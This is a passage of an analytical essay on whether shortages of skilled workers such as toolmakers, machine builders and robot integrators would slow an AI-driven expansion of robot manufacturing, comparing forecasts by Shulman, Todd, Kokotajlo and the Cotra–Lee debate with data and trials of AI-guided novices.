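The suppliers are a bigger concern. Making ten million humanoids a year would need 60 million planetary and 40 million cycloidal reducers, 20 times current production of each. Gear makers finish many precision gears on specialised grinding machines, so manufacturers would have to build more of those machines first.

If a grinding machine lasts 15 years, machine builders in a stable industry replace a fifteenth of the stock each year. To make the stock 20 times as large within three years, they would have to add 19 times the existing stock. That is more than six times the existing stock each year, or about 95 times their normal rate. A seemingly modest shortage of gearboxes can therefore lead to a severe shortage of the people who build, align and test the machines used to make gearboxes.

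The real increase would probably be smaller, because reducer makers could run their machines longer and firms that now grind gears for cars could switch to making them for robots. But Epoch's estimate that reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times is based mainly on comparisons with solar panels and batteries, and the labour estimate excludes the people needed to achieve that growth.

An integrator shortage would depend on how many plants opened at the same time. A company that built its plants one after another could send the same experienced team to each. Building 20 at once to meet a three-year schedule would require many more teams, or AI that could do much of their work.

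### Converting the car industry

Faster forecasts avoid much of the construction by using existing factories. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman compares the few hundred thousand industrial robots made each year with the more than 60 million cars. Converted car plants could make about a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same weight of machinery as they do now.

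Shulman expects AI to supply the skills by directing untrained people through headsets connected to smartphones. Shulman argues that factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, and that physical movement makes up perhaps 10 per cent of the work. If AI did the thinking, a rich country could get about ten times as much manual labour by moving people out of offices and other cognitive work.

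This is an important reply to concerns about a shortage of toolmakers, because much of their skill also lies in deciding what to do. But the share of time people spend moving their hands doesn't show how difficult the movements are. Polishing a mould, for example, may take little of a project's time and still be the step a beginner gets wrong.

Shulman's first phase combines people directed by AI with the existing robot industry, converted car plants and new facilities. He told Patel that within a year the robots could do more physical work than human arms and legs, and that their number could then double within months. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a later interview, also describes a machine economy that copies itself every few months.

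The writer Benjamin Todd worked out the car-factory estimate in more detail in 2025. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts with humanoids that cost about $100,000 each and a world output of perhaps 10,000 a year. If the cost falls by 20 per cent each time production doubles, a thousandfold increase brings it down to about $10,000:

$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ = about $10,700

A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, or roughly twice that with maintenance. Todd concludes that demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

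The estimate of factory capacity again uses weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. Todd assumes that conversion wastes half of this capacity and that a robot weighs 80 kilograms:

(135 billion × 0.5) / 80 = about 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion a year and suggests that carmakers could reach it in under five years. The calculation is better evidence for the billion than for the five years, because it measures how much metal and plastic the car industry handles. The five-year estimate comes from the wartime conversion of car companies to making planes and tanks. A billion humanoids a year is also 2,000 times as many as today's reducer production could supply.

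Without car factories, Todd expects a much slower expansion. Going from 10,000 to a billion takes about 17 years if production doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. These figures leave out help from AI or robots. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than historical precedents, which would cut the 17 years to roughly two to nine.

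### Kokotajlo's estimates

Kokotajlo gave two estimates in reply to Todd in the forum discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs*. For the first, Kokotajlo assumes that people run the expansion without superintelligence but with the urgency of the Second World War. Kokotajlo recalls that wartime production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in a year or two and then roughly doubled each year, and guesses from this that robot production could grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

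Todd pointed out that this is faster than the aircraft example supports. If production grew tenfold for two years and then doubled every year, it would take 12 years to reach a billion. Even at the growth rate of synthetic rubber, the fastest in Epoch's table, it would take seven and a half years.

The second estimate assumes that superintelligence is in charge and that governments waive regulations. Kokotajlo suggests that the superintelligence could study two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, and within a week produce a plan for converting existing factories to make about a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan would take six months. Production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence arriving, and most of the robots would be much better than today's.

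Kokotajlo's evidence for such speed is that some companies already move much faster than others. SpaceX, for example, seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and he expects superintelligence to outperform the best human managers by at least as large a factor. He also thinks advanced nanotechnology might speed up the expansion further, so he sees no clear upper limit.

The comparison between rocket companies is reasonable evidence that management matters, but weaker evidence about skilled labour, because both companies can hire experienced machinists and technicians, and a fast company may attract better ones. In Kokotajlo's own example, planning takes a week and the physical work takes six months, so nearly all the time goes to buying equipment, making tools, installing machines and getting them to work. Six months is close to the fastest conversions in Epoch's forecast,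 but those involved car companies switching to another kind of car.

### Robots in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns similar assumptions into a fictional scenario with two endings. In one, an AI company starts buying car factories in February 2028. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The company expects production of all new robots, including autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids, to reach a million a month by mid-2028. In the other ending, production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028.

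People do most of the early physical work in both endings. Displaced workers move to special economic zones, where the AI directs their work. It also tracks orders with every supplier. The bottleneck is still physical, because people have to buy and assemble equipment before the factories can produce anything.

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that this conversion goes about five times as fast as in the Second World War, which they call a reasonable guess. They also assume that by 2027 Tesla and other companies have built large fleets of robots and the factories to make them, so the scenario skips part of the bootstrapping stage. Tesla was still installing its first Optimus production lines in July 2026.

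Like Binder, they estimate that in the longer run an independent robot economy would double in about a year. They compare it to Tesla's Shanghai plant, which makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tons itself. But much of the cars' weight comes from suppliers as materials and parts, and a ton of car is easier to make than a ton of precision machinery.

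The team has since revised its dates for AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that events were moving at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace, and put the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. These revisions change when a conversion might begin but don't provide new evidence about how long it would take.

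### Objections to fast conversion

Several readers of Todd's estimate object to measuring factory capacity by weight. One points out, in a comment in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, that a humanoid has more parts per kilogram than a car, and that those parts need more machine time. Another suggests that a kilogram of robot needs about twice as much processing as a kilogram of car. Todd accepts the factor of two but notes that the estimate is only meant to be right to within a factor of ten.

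The amount of toolmaking depends more on the number of different parts than on their weight. A converted plant would need a new set of dies and fixtures whether the robot weighed 80 kilograms or 800.

A reader commenting below Todd's post goes further and argues that suppliers would be the bottleneck. Car factories depend on several layers of firms that make motors, pumps, seats and other parts, often in the same region. The reader thinks robots are less like cars than like surgical robots and chipmaking chambers, which technicians still build by hand, and that moving from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Figure's rate of one robot an hour suggests that this comparison is too pessimistic for final assembly, though it may still be fair for some precision parts.

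In the forum discussion, one commenter argues the opposite, saying that cars and humanoids both use batteries, motors, sensors and chips and need similar tolerances, and that a factory robot can be clumsy or need frequent charging. Another commenter notes that individuals have already made good mechanical hands. Dexterous robot hands might therefore be able to make more hands without new production lines. If that worked, early robots could multiply through craft production, which would be slow but would avoid much of the tooling.

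Suppliers may also refuse the work. One commenter recalls that Elon Musk had trouble persuading manufacturers to make unusually shaped car doors for Tesla, and can't imagine so many car factories converting so quickly. Enough money would persuade many firms, and in *AI 2027* factory owners compete to take part because they expect huge profits. But a specialist toolmaker with a full order book might still put its regular customers first, especially if the robot maker kept changing its designs.

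A commenter who has often flown to Monterrey, a Mexican city full of new factories, raises the objection closest to the skilled-labour question. Most passengers on those flights seemed to be technicians, many of them travelling to service machines their employers had made. When a robot's motor or touch sensor failed, two specialists might have to fly in and stay for days.

Todd replies that robot repair shops would become as common as car repair shops. The commenter answers that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with 45,000 for an average American driver, and would need about 22 times as much maintenance. Todd concedes that hardware costs could be twice the original estimate.

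This exchange is mostly about cost, and Todd is describing the situation after a large expansion. The first robot factories would open before there were any repair shops, and they would use new models whose faults few people had seen. The same specialists might have to repair the working robots and commission the next factory. Todd doubts that robot workers would speed up the early expansion much, because so many human workers are available, but few of those workers can repair and commission robots.

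The table below shows who would build the first factories in each forecast, and how long it would take.

| Forecast | Who builds the first factories | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Ordinary construction workers, engineers and managers; companies train operators during construction | 6–9 months in China, 2 years or more in most of the West, 6–10 months for a US conversion; plausibly 5–10 million humanoids a year after 3 years |
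| Shulman, interviewed by Patel | People under AI direction, using car plants and the existing robot industry | Under a year until robots do more physical work than people |
| Todd | Car companies and their workers, with no help from AI in the main estimate | Perhaps under 5 years to a billion robots a year; about 17 years at yearly doublings without car plants |
| Kokotajlo without superintelligence, in *Once robots can do physical jobs* | Human-run industry with wartime urgency | About 5 years to a billion a year |
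| Kokotajlo with superintelligence, in *Once robots can do physical jobs* | Existing factories under the direction of superintelligence | About 6 months to a million a year; about a year to a billion a year |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Displaced workers and converted car plants under AI direction | A million robots of all kinds a month by mid-2028 in one ending, about 5 months after conversion begins, and by the end of 2028 in the other |

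## The case that scarce skilled workers would set the pace

There are three arguments that skilled labour would be a bottleneck. The first is that even a company that builds a million robots a year may depend on machines that other firms build a few dozen at a time. The second is that installing robots takes a lot of work that differs from site to site, and the third is that few people know how to do that work.

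The argument has five steps. Only a few units of each type of early equipment are built (1), simplifying the work for less skilled people doesn't pay (2), people who already have the skills must therefore do it (3), such workers are scarce and new ones take a long time to train (4), and so skilled workers set the pace (5).

### The fall in volume up the supply chain

A machine tool lasts for years and makes thousands of parts in each of them, so a factory needs far fewer machines than parts. The number of machines is:

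M = V × h / H

V is the number of parts needed each year, h is the machine hours each part takes, and H is the hours each machine runs per year.

Take the precision reducers in a humanoid's joints. With the ten planetary and cycloidal reducers per robot that Denain and Rivière assume, a million humanoids a year need 10 million of them, leaving aside the smaller reducers in the wrists and fingers. Suppose each one needs half an hour of grinding, and a grinding machine runs for 5,000 hours a year. (These times, and the others in this example, are only illustrative.) The reducer makers then need:

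10 million × 0.5 / 5,000 = 1,000 grinding machines

A grinding machine can only be accurate if its own slides are straight, so its builder finishes them on a larger precision machine. If this takes 100 hours for each grinder, and the builder has to deliver all 1,000 in a year, it needs:

1,000 × 100 / 5,000 = 20 large machines

| Product | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1 million a year |
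| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 10 million a year |
| Gear grinding machines | 1,000 |
| Large machines for finishing the grinders' slides | 20 |

A company assembling a million robots can justify splitting the work into jobs that novices learn in days, but one building 20 large machines probably can't, so it will rely on experienced fitters to align each machine by hand.

The case is less obvious for the 1,000 grinding machines, because a complicated machine takes more skilled hours to build than a robot does, so a redesign can save more hours on each one. If the redesign took 50,000 skilled hours and saved 500 on each grinder, it would save as many hours as it took after 100 machines. So the fall in volume supports premises 1 and 2, but in this example it supports premise 2 only for the 20 large machines at the top of the chain.

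Small numbers also mean little skilled work in total. If each large machine takes 5,000 skilled hours, all 20 take 100,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 50 people. Finding them is easy if the skill is common, but much harder if only two or three firms in the world build that kind of machine.

The order of the work may cause more delay than the amount. Nobody can finish the extra grinders without the large machines, and the reducer maker can't expand without the grinders. If the large machines, the grinders and the new reducer lines each take eight months, the extra reducers arrive two years after the first order. Firms could overlap these steps, because the first large machine can start work before the twentieth is complete, and existing machines can make some of the grinders. But a shortage of fitters at the first step would still delay every later one, so a few dozen people could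 set the pace of a much larger expansion, as premise 5 requires.

Shulman has a reply to this, based on the extreme case of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Each machine has thousands of parts, including some that no other company uses and that no standard equipment exists to make. In the interview with Patel, Shulman argues that if the world made 10 or 100 times as many chips, the suppliers of these parts would benefit from economies of scale and their work would become more like mass production.

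The same reasoning applies to reducers. If robot output grew another hundredfold, the number of large machines would rise from 20 to 2,000, and their builder could easily justify deskilling the work. But if output doubled every year, a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years and a hundredfold increase 6.6 years. Craft workshops would have to supply the machines for the early doublings.

Shulman is also describing a world where chip technology has stopped advancing, so factories can make the same chips for a long time. Robot designs, by contrast, would probably change quickly at the start of an industrial explosion. These changes would matter less for gear grinders than for moulds, because a grinder can make gears for many different robots.

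Shulman's argument can apply from the start if customers order far enough ahead. A builder with firm orders for 2,000 large machines over six years could afford to start the redesign immediately, although this would use skilled hours that it also needs for the first machines. Without such orders, it would be taking a large risk, because it would be left with the extra capacity if the boom ended. It might therefore expand cautiously even while its customers were desperate for machines.

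### What it takes to install a robot

Factories already make robot arms in large numbers, but setting one up for a particular job at a particular site is still custom work. Someone has to choose or design the gripper, position the parts, make the area safe and program the movements.

This usually costs more than the robot. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, put sales of industrial robots at $8.7 billion in 2012, according to Robohub's *Competing sales reports for industrial robotics*. With software, peripherals and systems engineering, the total was about $26 billion, so buyers spent roughly two dollars on them for every dollar on robots. The Robot Report's more recent estimate of $32 billion also triples the value of robot sales. Tripling may have become a convention, so its reuse is not strong evidence that the ratio has stayed the same.

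Zane Michael, a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, gives a higher figure in *What are Integration Costs?*, a page by the robotics vendor Inbolt. His rule of thumb is that a complete system, ready to make parts on the customer's floor, costs four to six times as much as the robot. A system built around a $20,000 arm would cost $80,000 to $120,000. Some of that money buys grippers, sensors and safety fences, so the multiple overstates the skilled labour in each installation.

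High integration costs help explain why few manufacturers use robots. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* found that only 8.22 per cent of German manufacturing plants had any in 2018, and that the top 5 per cent of robot-using plants owned more than half of the robots. *I Haven’t Worked in Industry, But I’m Right About America’s Robot Problem* (2025), an essay from the US think tank ITIF, gives a similar figure of 8.3 per cent for American manufacturers and reports that another 55 per cent thought robots were not applicable to their business.

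Smaller American factories seem to have added very few robots. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) visited 34 companies with 500 employees or fewer, and only one had bought many robots in the previous five years, according to Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*. That company had the money because a Japanese multinational had acquired it. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told a conference covered by MIT Sloan that high integration costs, design limitations and workforce problems were among the reasons for the low use of robots.

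Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, used Danish records to study firms that buy robots. These firms spent an average of about $600,000 on robot machinery, about 90 per cent of it in a single year. The typical buyer had about five times as many employees as other firms in its industry. Humlum models the purchase as a large one-time cost, which favours firms with a lot of output.

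After adopting robots, the firms spent 20 per cent less on production workers' wages, but their total wage bill rose by 8 per cent because they employed more technicians, engineers and researchers. If the first robot factories followed this pattern, automating them would reduce the need for assemblers, who can be trained quickly, and increase the need for technicians, who take longer to train.

Most firms hire an outside integrator to install robots. Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, traced purchases between Hungarian companies and found that 95 per cent of robot users bought through integrators. The firms that imported robots directly were larger. A big robot maker could also do its own integration, as Figure largely did in designing its line, but it would recruit from the same pool of experienced people.

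The Hungarian data also give a rough idea of how fast integration can grow. Between 2015 and 2021 the number of integrators rose from 234 to 309, while the number of firms buying from them each year rose from 1,766 to 3,216. The average integrator therefore went from about 7.5 customers a year to 10.4. So the customer base can grow faster than the number of integrators, but it still didn't double in those six years. Demand probably limited that growth too, so it doesn't show how fast integrators could expand in an emergency.

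Robot companies in the United States already complain of a shortage. At a June 2026 discussion reported by Manufacturing Dive, Zach Tomkinson of the robot maker Standard Bots said the lack of integrators was the main shortage slowing deployments. Michael Perry of Persona AI, which is developing humanoids for shipyards, said that even a perfect robot would take two years to deploy at scale. Both companies sell robots, so they have an interest in blaming delays on something other than their product. Still, Perry's estimate directly supports premise 5, because it describes a delay that remains after the robot works.

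The low share of manufacturers using robots is weaker evidence than it seems, because a workshop with ten employees counts as much as a car plant. Humlum notes that firms with robots account for half of all manufacturing sales in Denmark. A robot factory would be a large plant, and its owner could reuse much of the integration work at each new site.

Many of the factory's suppliers are small firms that make moulds, fixtures and special parts to order, the kind of firm that has found robots least useful. Brett Conner of the Society of Manufacturing Engineers told a reporter from the City University of New York's journalism school that small and medium-sized businesses always lag in adopting new technology. Larger companies rely on these businesses for materials and parts.

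A better reply is that AI could make robots much less sensitive to variation. Path Robotics makes welding machines that can detect differences between parts and adapt to them. The military shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls recently became a partner, and one of its representatives said the technology would help when the company needs "10,000 things done just once." Trener Robotics, another company in CUNY's report, sells software that lets standard industrial robots take instructions in plain English instead of code.

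If this works for many kinds of task, low volume will be less of a reason to use a skilled person, and premise 2 will be much weaker. But the shipbuilder was describing what it hoped to achieve, and robots have been welding for decades. Easier programming also removes only part of an integrator's work. Someone still has to install the equipment, wire it, make it safe and find out why it has stopped.

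### How many skilled people there are

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 56,700 toolmakers and 288,300 machinists in the US in 2025, little changed from 2024. Many of the toolmakers could retire within the next few years. Data USA's *Tool & die makers*, which has a slightly lower estimate of their number, puts their average age at 50.7 in 2024, with about half between 50 and 64 and nearly a fifth between 60 and 64.

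Toolmakers and millwrights take years to replace. Millwright apprenticeships last up to four years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Apprentices also need teachers. If every American toolmaker took on one apprentice for four years, and nobody retired, the number of toolmakers would double in that time, while an automated economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold. If teaching took up a fifth of each toolmaker's time, the country would lose the work of about 11,000 toolmakers until the apprentices became useful. This supports premise 4 well, at least if people have to learn the whole trade in the usual way.

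However, toolmakers' wages don't suggest that they are extremely scarce today. Their median pay was $64,050 in May 2025, only about 26 per cent more than the median for all workers. The Bureau still projects that toolmaking jobs will decline by 9 per cent by 2035. There may be local shortages, but the bottleneck argument mainly depends on a sudden rise in demand. Higher pay could then bring back some people who had retired or moved to other jobs. Data USA's figures imply that there were about 6,600 fewer toolmakers in 2024 than in 2014.

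The best figures for integrators are counts of companies. Stieler's consulting firm compiled a database of 4,296 integrators, machine builders and distributors, described in *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year* (Stieler, 2026). Of the firms with known staff numbers, 54 per cent have fewer than 50 employees. The database lists 536 companies in the United States and 441 in China, but Stieler says China has thousands, many too small to have a website.

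The number of robots that companies install is a better guide to how much work they can do than the number of companies. Tomkinson said at the June discussion that China had installed nearly ten times as many robots as the United States in the previous year. Even if Chinese installations are simpler on average, China must have far more people with recent experience of integrating robots. A shortage of integrators is therefore a much more plausible obstacle to an American expansion than to a Chinese one. The installation figures don't show whether China has enough toolmakers and machinists, whose work comes earlier.

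### The debate between Lee and Cotra

Even when a trade has enough workers, they may not be able to pass on what they know. The role of this tacit knowledge is one of the main disagreements in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*.

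They were forecasting when AI would become self-sufficient. Cotra had defined this in a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a set of AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of the AIs even if every human died. The AIs would have to run the mines, power plants, chip factories and robot factories by themselves. Cotra thinks this will probably happen within ten years and might happen within five. Lee thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that it will happen within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

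Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the chip factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody else knows, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. An AI that had read all the textbooks might be in the same position as the remaining humans.

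Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI systems on this tacit knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs is profitable. Cotra also argues that AI may become very good at learning unfamiliar work. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee's example is harsher than the bootstrapping stage would be, because in that stage the experts would still be alive to answer questions, correct mistakes and let an AI watch them work. But a new robot factory would be worse off in one way than a chip plant that had lost its staff, since nobody would yet have tacit knowledge of a production line that had never run.

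Training AI on experts' knowledge should work best where many people do similar work, because that provides many examples to learn from and large potential savings in wages. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that there may be less incentive to train AI this way for the many parts and materials further up the supply chain. The problem would be especially severe for a company that builds just 20 large machines and might employ only a few dozen people with the relevant skills.

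Cotra replies that general-purpose robotics would cover most of these jobs. She compares it with language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions around the same time because their developers trained them on a very wide range of material. If physical skills transfer that well, an AI wouldn't need separate training for every rare job. Otherwise, it would have to learn more of the bespoke work by trial and error. That could be slow even for a very capable AI, since it would have to wait for someone to cut and test a trial mould before learning what was wrong.

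Cotra and Lee come closer to agreement on whether the workers need to be skilled. Cotra asked about an earlier milestone, in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee agreed that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can do at a reasonable cost. Cotra suggested that thousands of people might be enough, but Lee thought it would take tens of millions. He argued that someone has to be at each mine, climb each telephone pole and crawl through each narrow space, and that people in one place can't do the work in another.

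This is an important concession from someone who expects full automation to take so long. If the work needs no particular training, tens of millions of people are a small part of the world's workforce. Lee is pessimistic largely because he thinks robot bodies are still far less dexterous, durable and easy to repair than they need to be. He expects that a specialised robot will usually do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person will do the rest. Someone could accept his 50-year forecast and still expect the bootstrapping stage to be short, because it ends when factories can expand without scarce skills, even if they still employ many people.

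Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on whether the AI has enough knowledge to direct an untrained worker. The vanished chip workers are a reason to doubt that it would at first, especially when the work is rarely done and a mistake ruins an expensive part.

Cotra's forecast also allows for some delay. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that once AI had the necessary abilities, she doubts physical bottlenecks or other obstacles would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the industry by then, which would make the last steps quicker. If they had not, the delay might be longer, since the first robot factories would still need their machines and tooling.

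## The case that AI would remove the need for scarce skills

Each premise of the bottleneck argument supports the next, so the argument fails if AI makes any one of them false. AI might do this in four main ways.

| Route | How the work would get done | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | Untrained people do the physical work and an AI supplies the knowledge | 3, that people who already have the skill must do the work, and 4, that new ones are slow to train |
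| Cheap design | AI does most of the engineering that makes a job simple enough for novices | 2, that deskilling doesn't pay at low volumes |
| Capable robots | AI controls machines that do the skilled work | 3 |
| Flexible machines | General-purpose machines make parts without moulds or dies | 1, that the early equipment is few of a kind |

### AI-directed labour

Forethought expects AI-directed labour to arrive before fully automated factories because it needs better AI but not better robots. The AI could advise each worker and use recordings from the factory floor to improve the whole plant. It could also follow everyone's progress on a large project and adjust the plan accordingly.

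Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or about 10

The first 2 and the 3 are the gains from better workers and better-run firms that Forethought also uses in its doubling-time estimate. The last 2 comes from office workers moving into manual jobs once AI has taken over their old work. The estimate is for physical work in general, and it is doubtful whether any of the three numbers applies to bespoke work.

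The figure for individual workers comes from studies of mostly routine jobs. One of them, *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023), analysed 2.6 million records of 540 people unpacking deliveries in a British retailer's warehouse. The job needed few formal qualifications. On products of average difficulty, the most productive tenth of workers were 1.9 times as fast as the least productive tenth. But the product affected speed much more than the worker did. An average worker handled the easiest products 4.6 times as fast as the hardest. Good advice can narrow the gap between workers, but it may help less with a job that is difficult for everyone.

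Workers' output also seems to vary more in skilled jobs. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) found that the standard deviation of workers' output was about 19 per cent of the average in simple jobs, 32 per cent in moderately complex ones and 48 per cent in highly complex ones. A worker three standard deviations above the average would therefore produce about 1.6 times the average output in a simple job and 2.4 times in a highly complex one. So Forethought's factor of 2 could be too low for toolmakers.

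However, both studies compare people who already do the job. A slow warehouse worker still empties the container, but an office worker who polishes a mould badly may ruin it. If novices under AI direction spoiled half their moulds, each good mould would take two attempts on average, and each attempt could use weeks of machine time.

The factor of 3 for better-run firms has a similar weakness. *Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity* (Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues) linked US data on occupations to data on factory output and found that a plant's productivity is strongly related to its tasks and its workers' skills. Some of the advantage of top firms may therefore come from employing skilled people, and a firm full of novices wouldn't get that part from better management alone. The gain would also be smaller in smelters and chemical plants than in maintenance and repair, because those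 plants already run day and night.

The last factor matters most for the skilled trades, and 2 is probably the wrong number for them. Toolmakers are so rare that moving one American worker in a thousand into toolmaking would more than double the trade. If office workers can learn to finish moulds to an acceptable standard under AI direction, the number of people who can do that work could rise by far more than a factor of two. Otherwise, it won't rise at all. The tenfold estimate may be about right for an average factory, but it probably doesn't apply to toolmaking.

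### Trials with novices

Small trials provide some evidence on this, although none took place in a tool shop. Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026), in *WeldAR*, fitted a headset into a welding helmet and a motion tracker onto the torch. While people welded, the headset showed them whether they were moving at the right speed and holding the torch at the right distance and angles. The 24 participants had no welding training. Each had one 25-minute session with the headset and one with instructional videos, and half started with the headset. At the end of each session, they welded six lines without help.

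In the first of these tests, people who had trained with the headset controlled the torch better than people who had watched the videos, and they kept up that standard after switching to the videos. Most of the improvement was in speed and in one of the two angles. Their control of the torch's distance from the metal was no better.

This is encouraging, because welding instructors usually teach these skills by watching and correcting each student. But the task was to weld short lines on flat steel, and Xu and colleagues measured torch movement, not weld strength. They compared the headset with videos, not an instructor. Experts had also set the correct speed, distance and angles in advance, whereas finding those settings is often part of the job during commissioning.

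Guidance seems to help most when the work is unfamiliar. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) describes a trial in which 29 scrub nurses assembled surgical instruments during a simulated operation, using either a paper manual or a headset that showed each step. The headset helped nurses who had used the instruments fewer than four times, and the benefit disappeared between four and six uses. The headset also cut reported mental effort from 76 to 43 on a 100-point scale. In bespoke work everyone is on their first few attempts, so it is a good candidate for this kind of help. But the nurses were professionals, and somebody already knew how to assemble the instruments.

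AI can now generate the instructions as well. *Generative Tutorial* (2026) describes a trial in which 24 people did physical tasks with AI-generated visual instructions, which had some advantages. The procedures were fixed, though, and the trial did not test whether the AI could plan a task or adapt when something went wrong.

The largest trial required both, and its results were disappointing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete biology tasks, including growing cells and assembling DNA. Participants had no instructor or written procedure and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best language models available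 in the summer of 2025.

| Result | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Combining the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further through the procedures, and those who succeeded in growing cells did so about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many experts had predicted a larger effect, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, which ran the trial.

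Of these trials, this one is most like setting up a first factory, because participants had to work out a long physical procedure and find their own mistakes. It is still a pessimistic guide to how much AI could help, because the AI could look at photographs that participants uploaded but did not watch them work, and models have improved a great deal since.

The UK's AI Security Institute is more optimistic. According to Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices with a language model can succeed at difficult laboratory work. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates current models as up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments. The two sets of findings are compatible, since some novices succeed without AI too. The troubleshooting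 result is particularly relevant to factories, because much of commissioning is finding out why something doesn't work.

Two tests by the AI company Anthropic give an idea of how quickly the technology is changing. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who were not robotics experts split into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Anthropic's model, Claude, took about half as long as the other team. Anthropic found that Claude could not yet do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, a newer version completed some of the same tasks about 20 times as fast as the quickest human team, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams*. A researcher still had to plug in the laptop and approve commands.

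The company was testing its own product, and the second test involved only three trials. But connecting to unfamiliar equipment and programming it is a large part of an integrator's job, and in this case AI went from assisting people to needing someone only for the simplest physical steps.

### Cheap design

Eric Drexler, the engineer who writes AI Prospects, thinks forecasters pay too much attention to robots and too little to design. Suppose making a product takes 1,000 motions. A manufacturer could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, or a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

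But someone has to design all those devices and make their parts. Drexler expects AI to take over the design. CNC machines and 3D printers could then make the parts with very little labour, as long as the AI designs parts those machines can make. Someone would still have to assemble the parts into a working machine. This is hard, but Drexler thinks it would happen too rarely to matter much.

The share of labour spent assembling and installing machinery depends on how fast the industry is growing. Suppose the machinery for a production line takes 20,000 skilled hours to assemble and install and lasts ten years, and the 300 people who run the line work about 600,000 hours a year in total. If the industry isn't growing, it replaces a tenth of its machinery each year, which takes 2,000 hours per line, or about 0.3 per cent of all labour. If the number of lines doubles every year, the industry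 has to build a new line for every existing one, and the share rises to about 3 per cent.

Production can't start until the first line opens. If only 20 people can assemble the line's machinery and they need six months, thousands of other assemblers would have to wait that long to start work. Drexler expects manufacturers to mass-produce the production machines once output has to grow enormously, with people helping where necessary. That would solve the problem for later factories but not for the first few.

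Cheap design affects the bottleneck more directly by lowering the break-even volume for deskilling. If AI does a share *a* of the redesign, the break-even volume in skilled hours becomes:

N*ₕ = (1 − a)H / h

Here H is the number of skilled hours the redesign would take without AI, and h is the number it saves on each unit. A redesign that takes 20,000 hours and saves 10 hours a unit breaks even at 2,000 units. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, people have to do only 2,000 hours, and the redesign breaks even at 200 units. At one robot a day, breaking even would then take less than seven months instead of five and a half years.

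AI could also make redesigns worthwhile for firms further up the supply chain, even when they have few orders. A redesign with the same costs and savings as the one for gear grinders would break even after 100 machines, too many for a firm with orders for 20 large ones. If AI did 90 per cent of the redesign, the firm would break even after 10.

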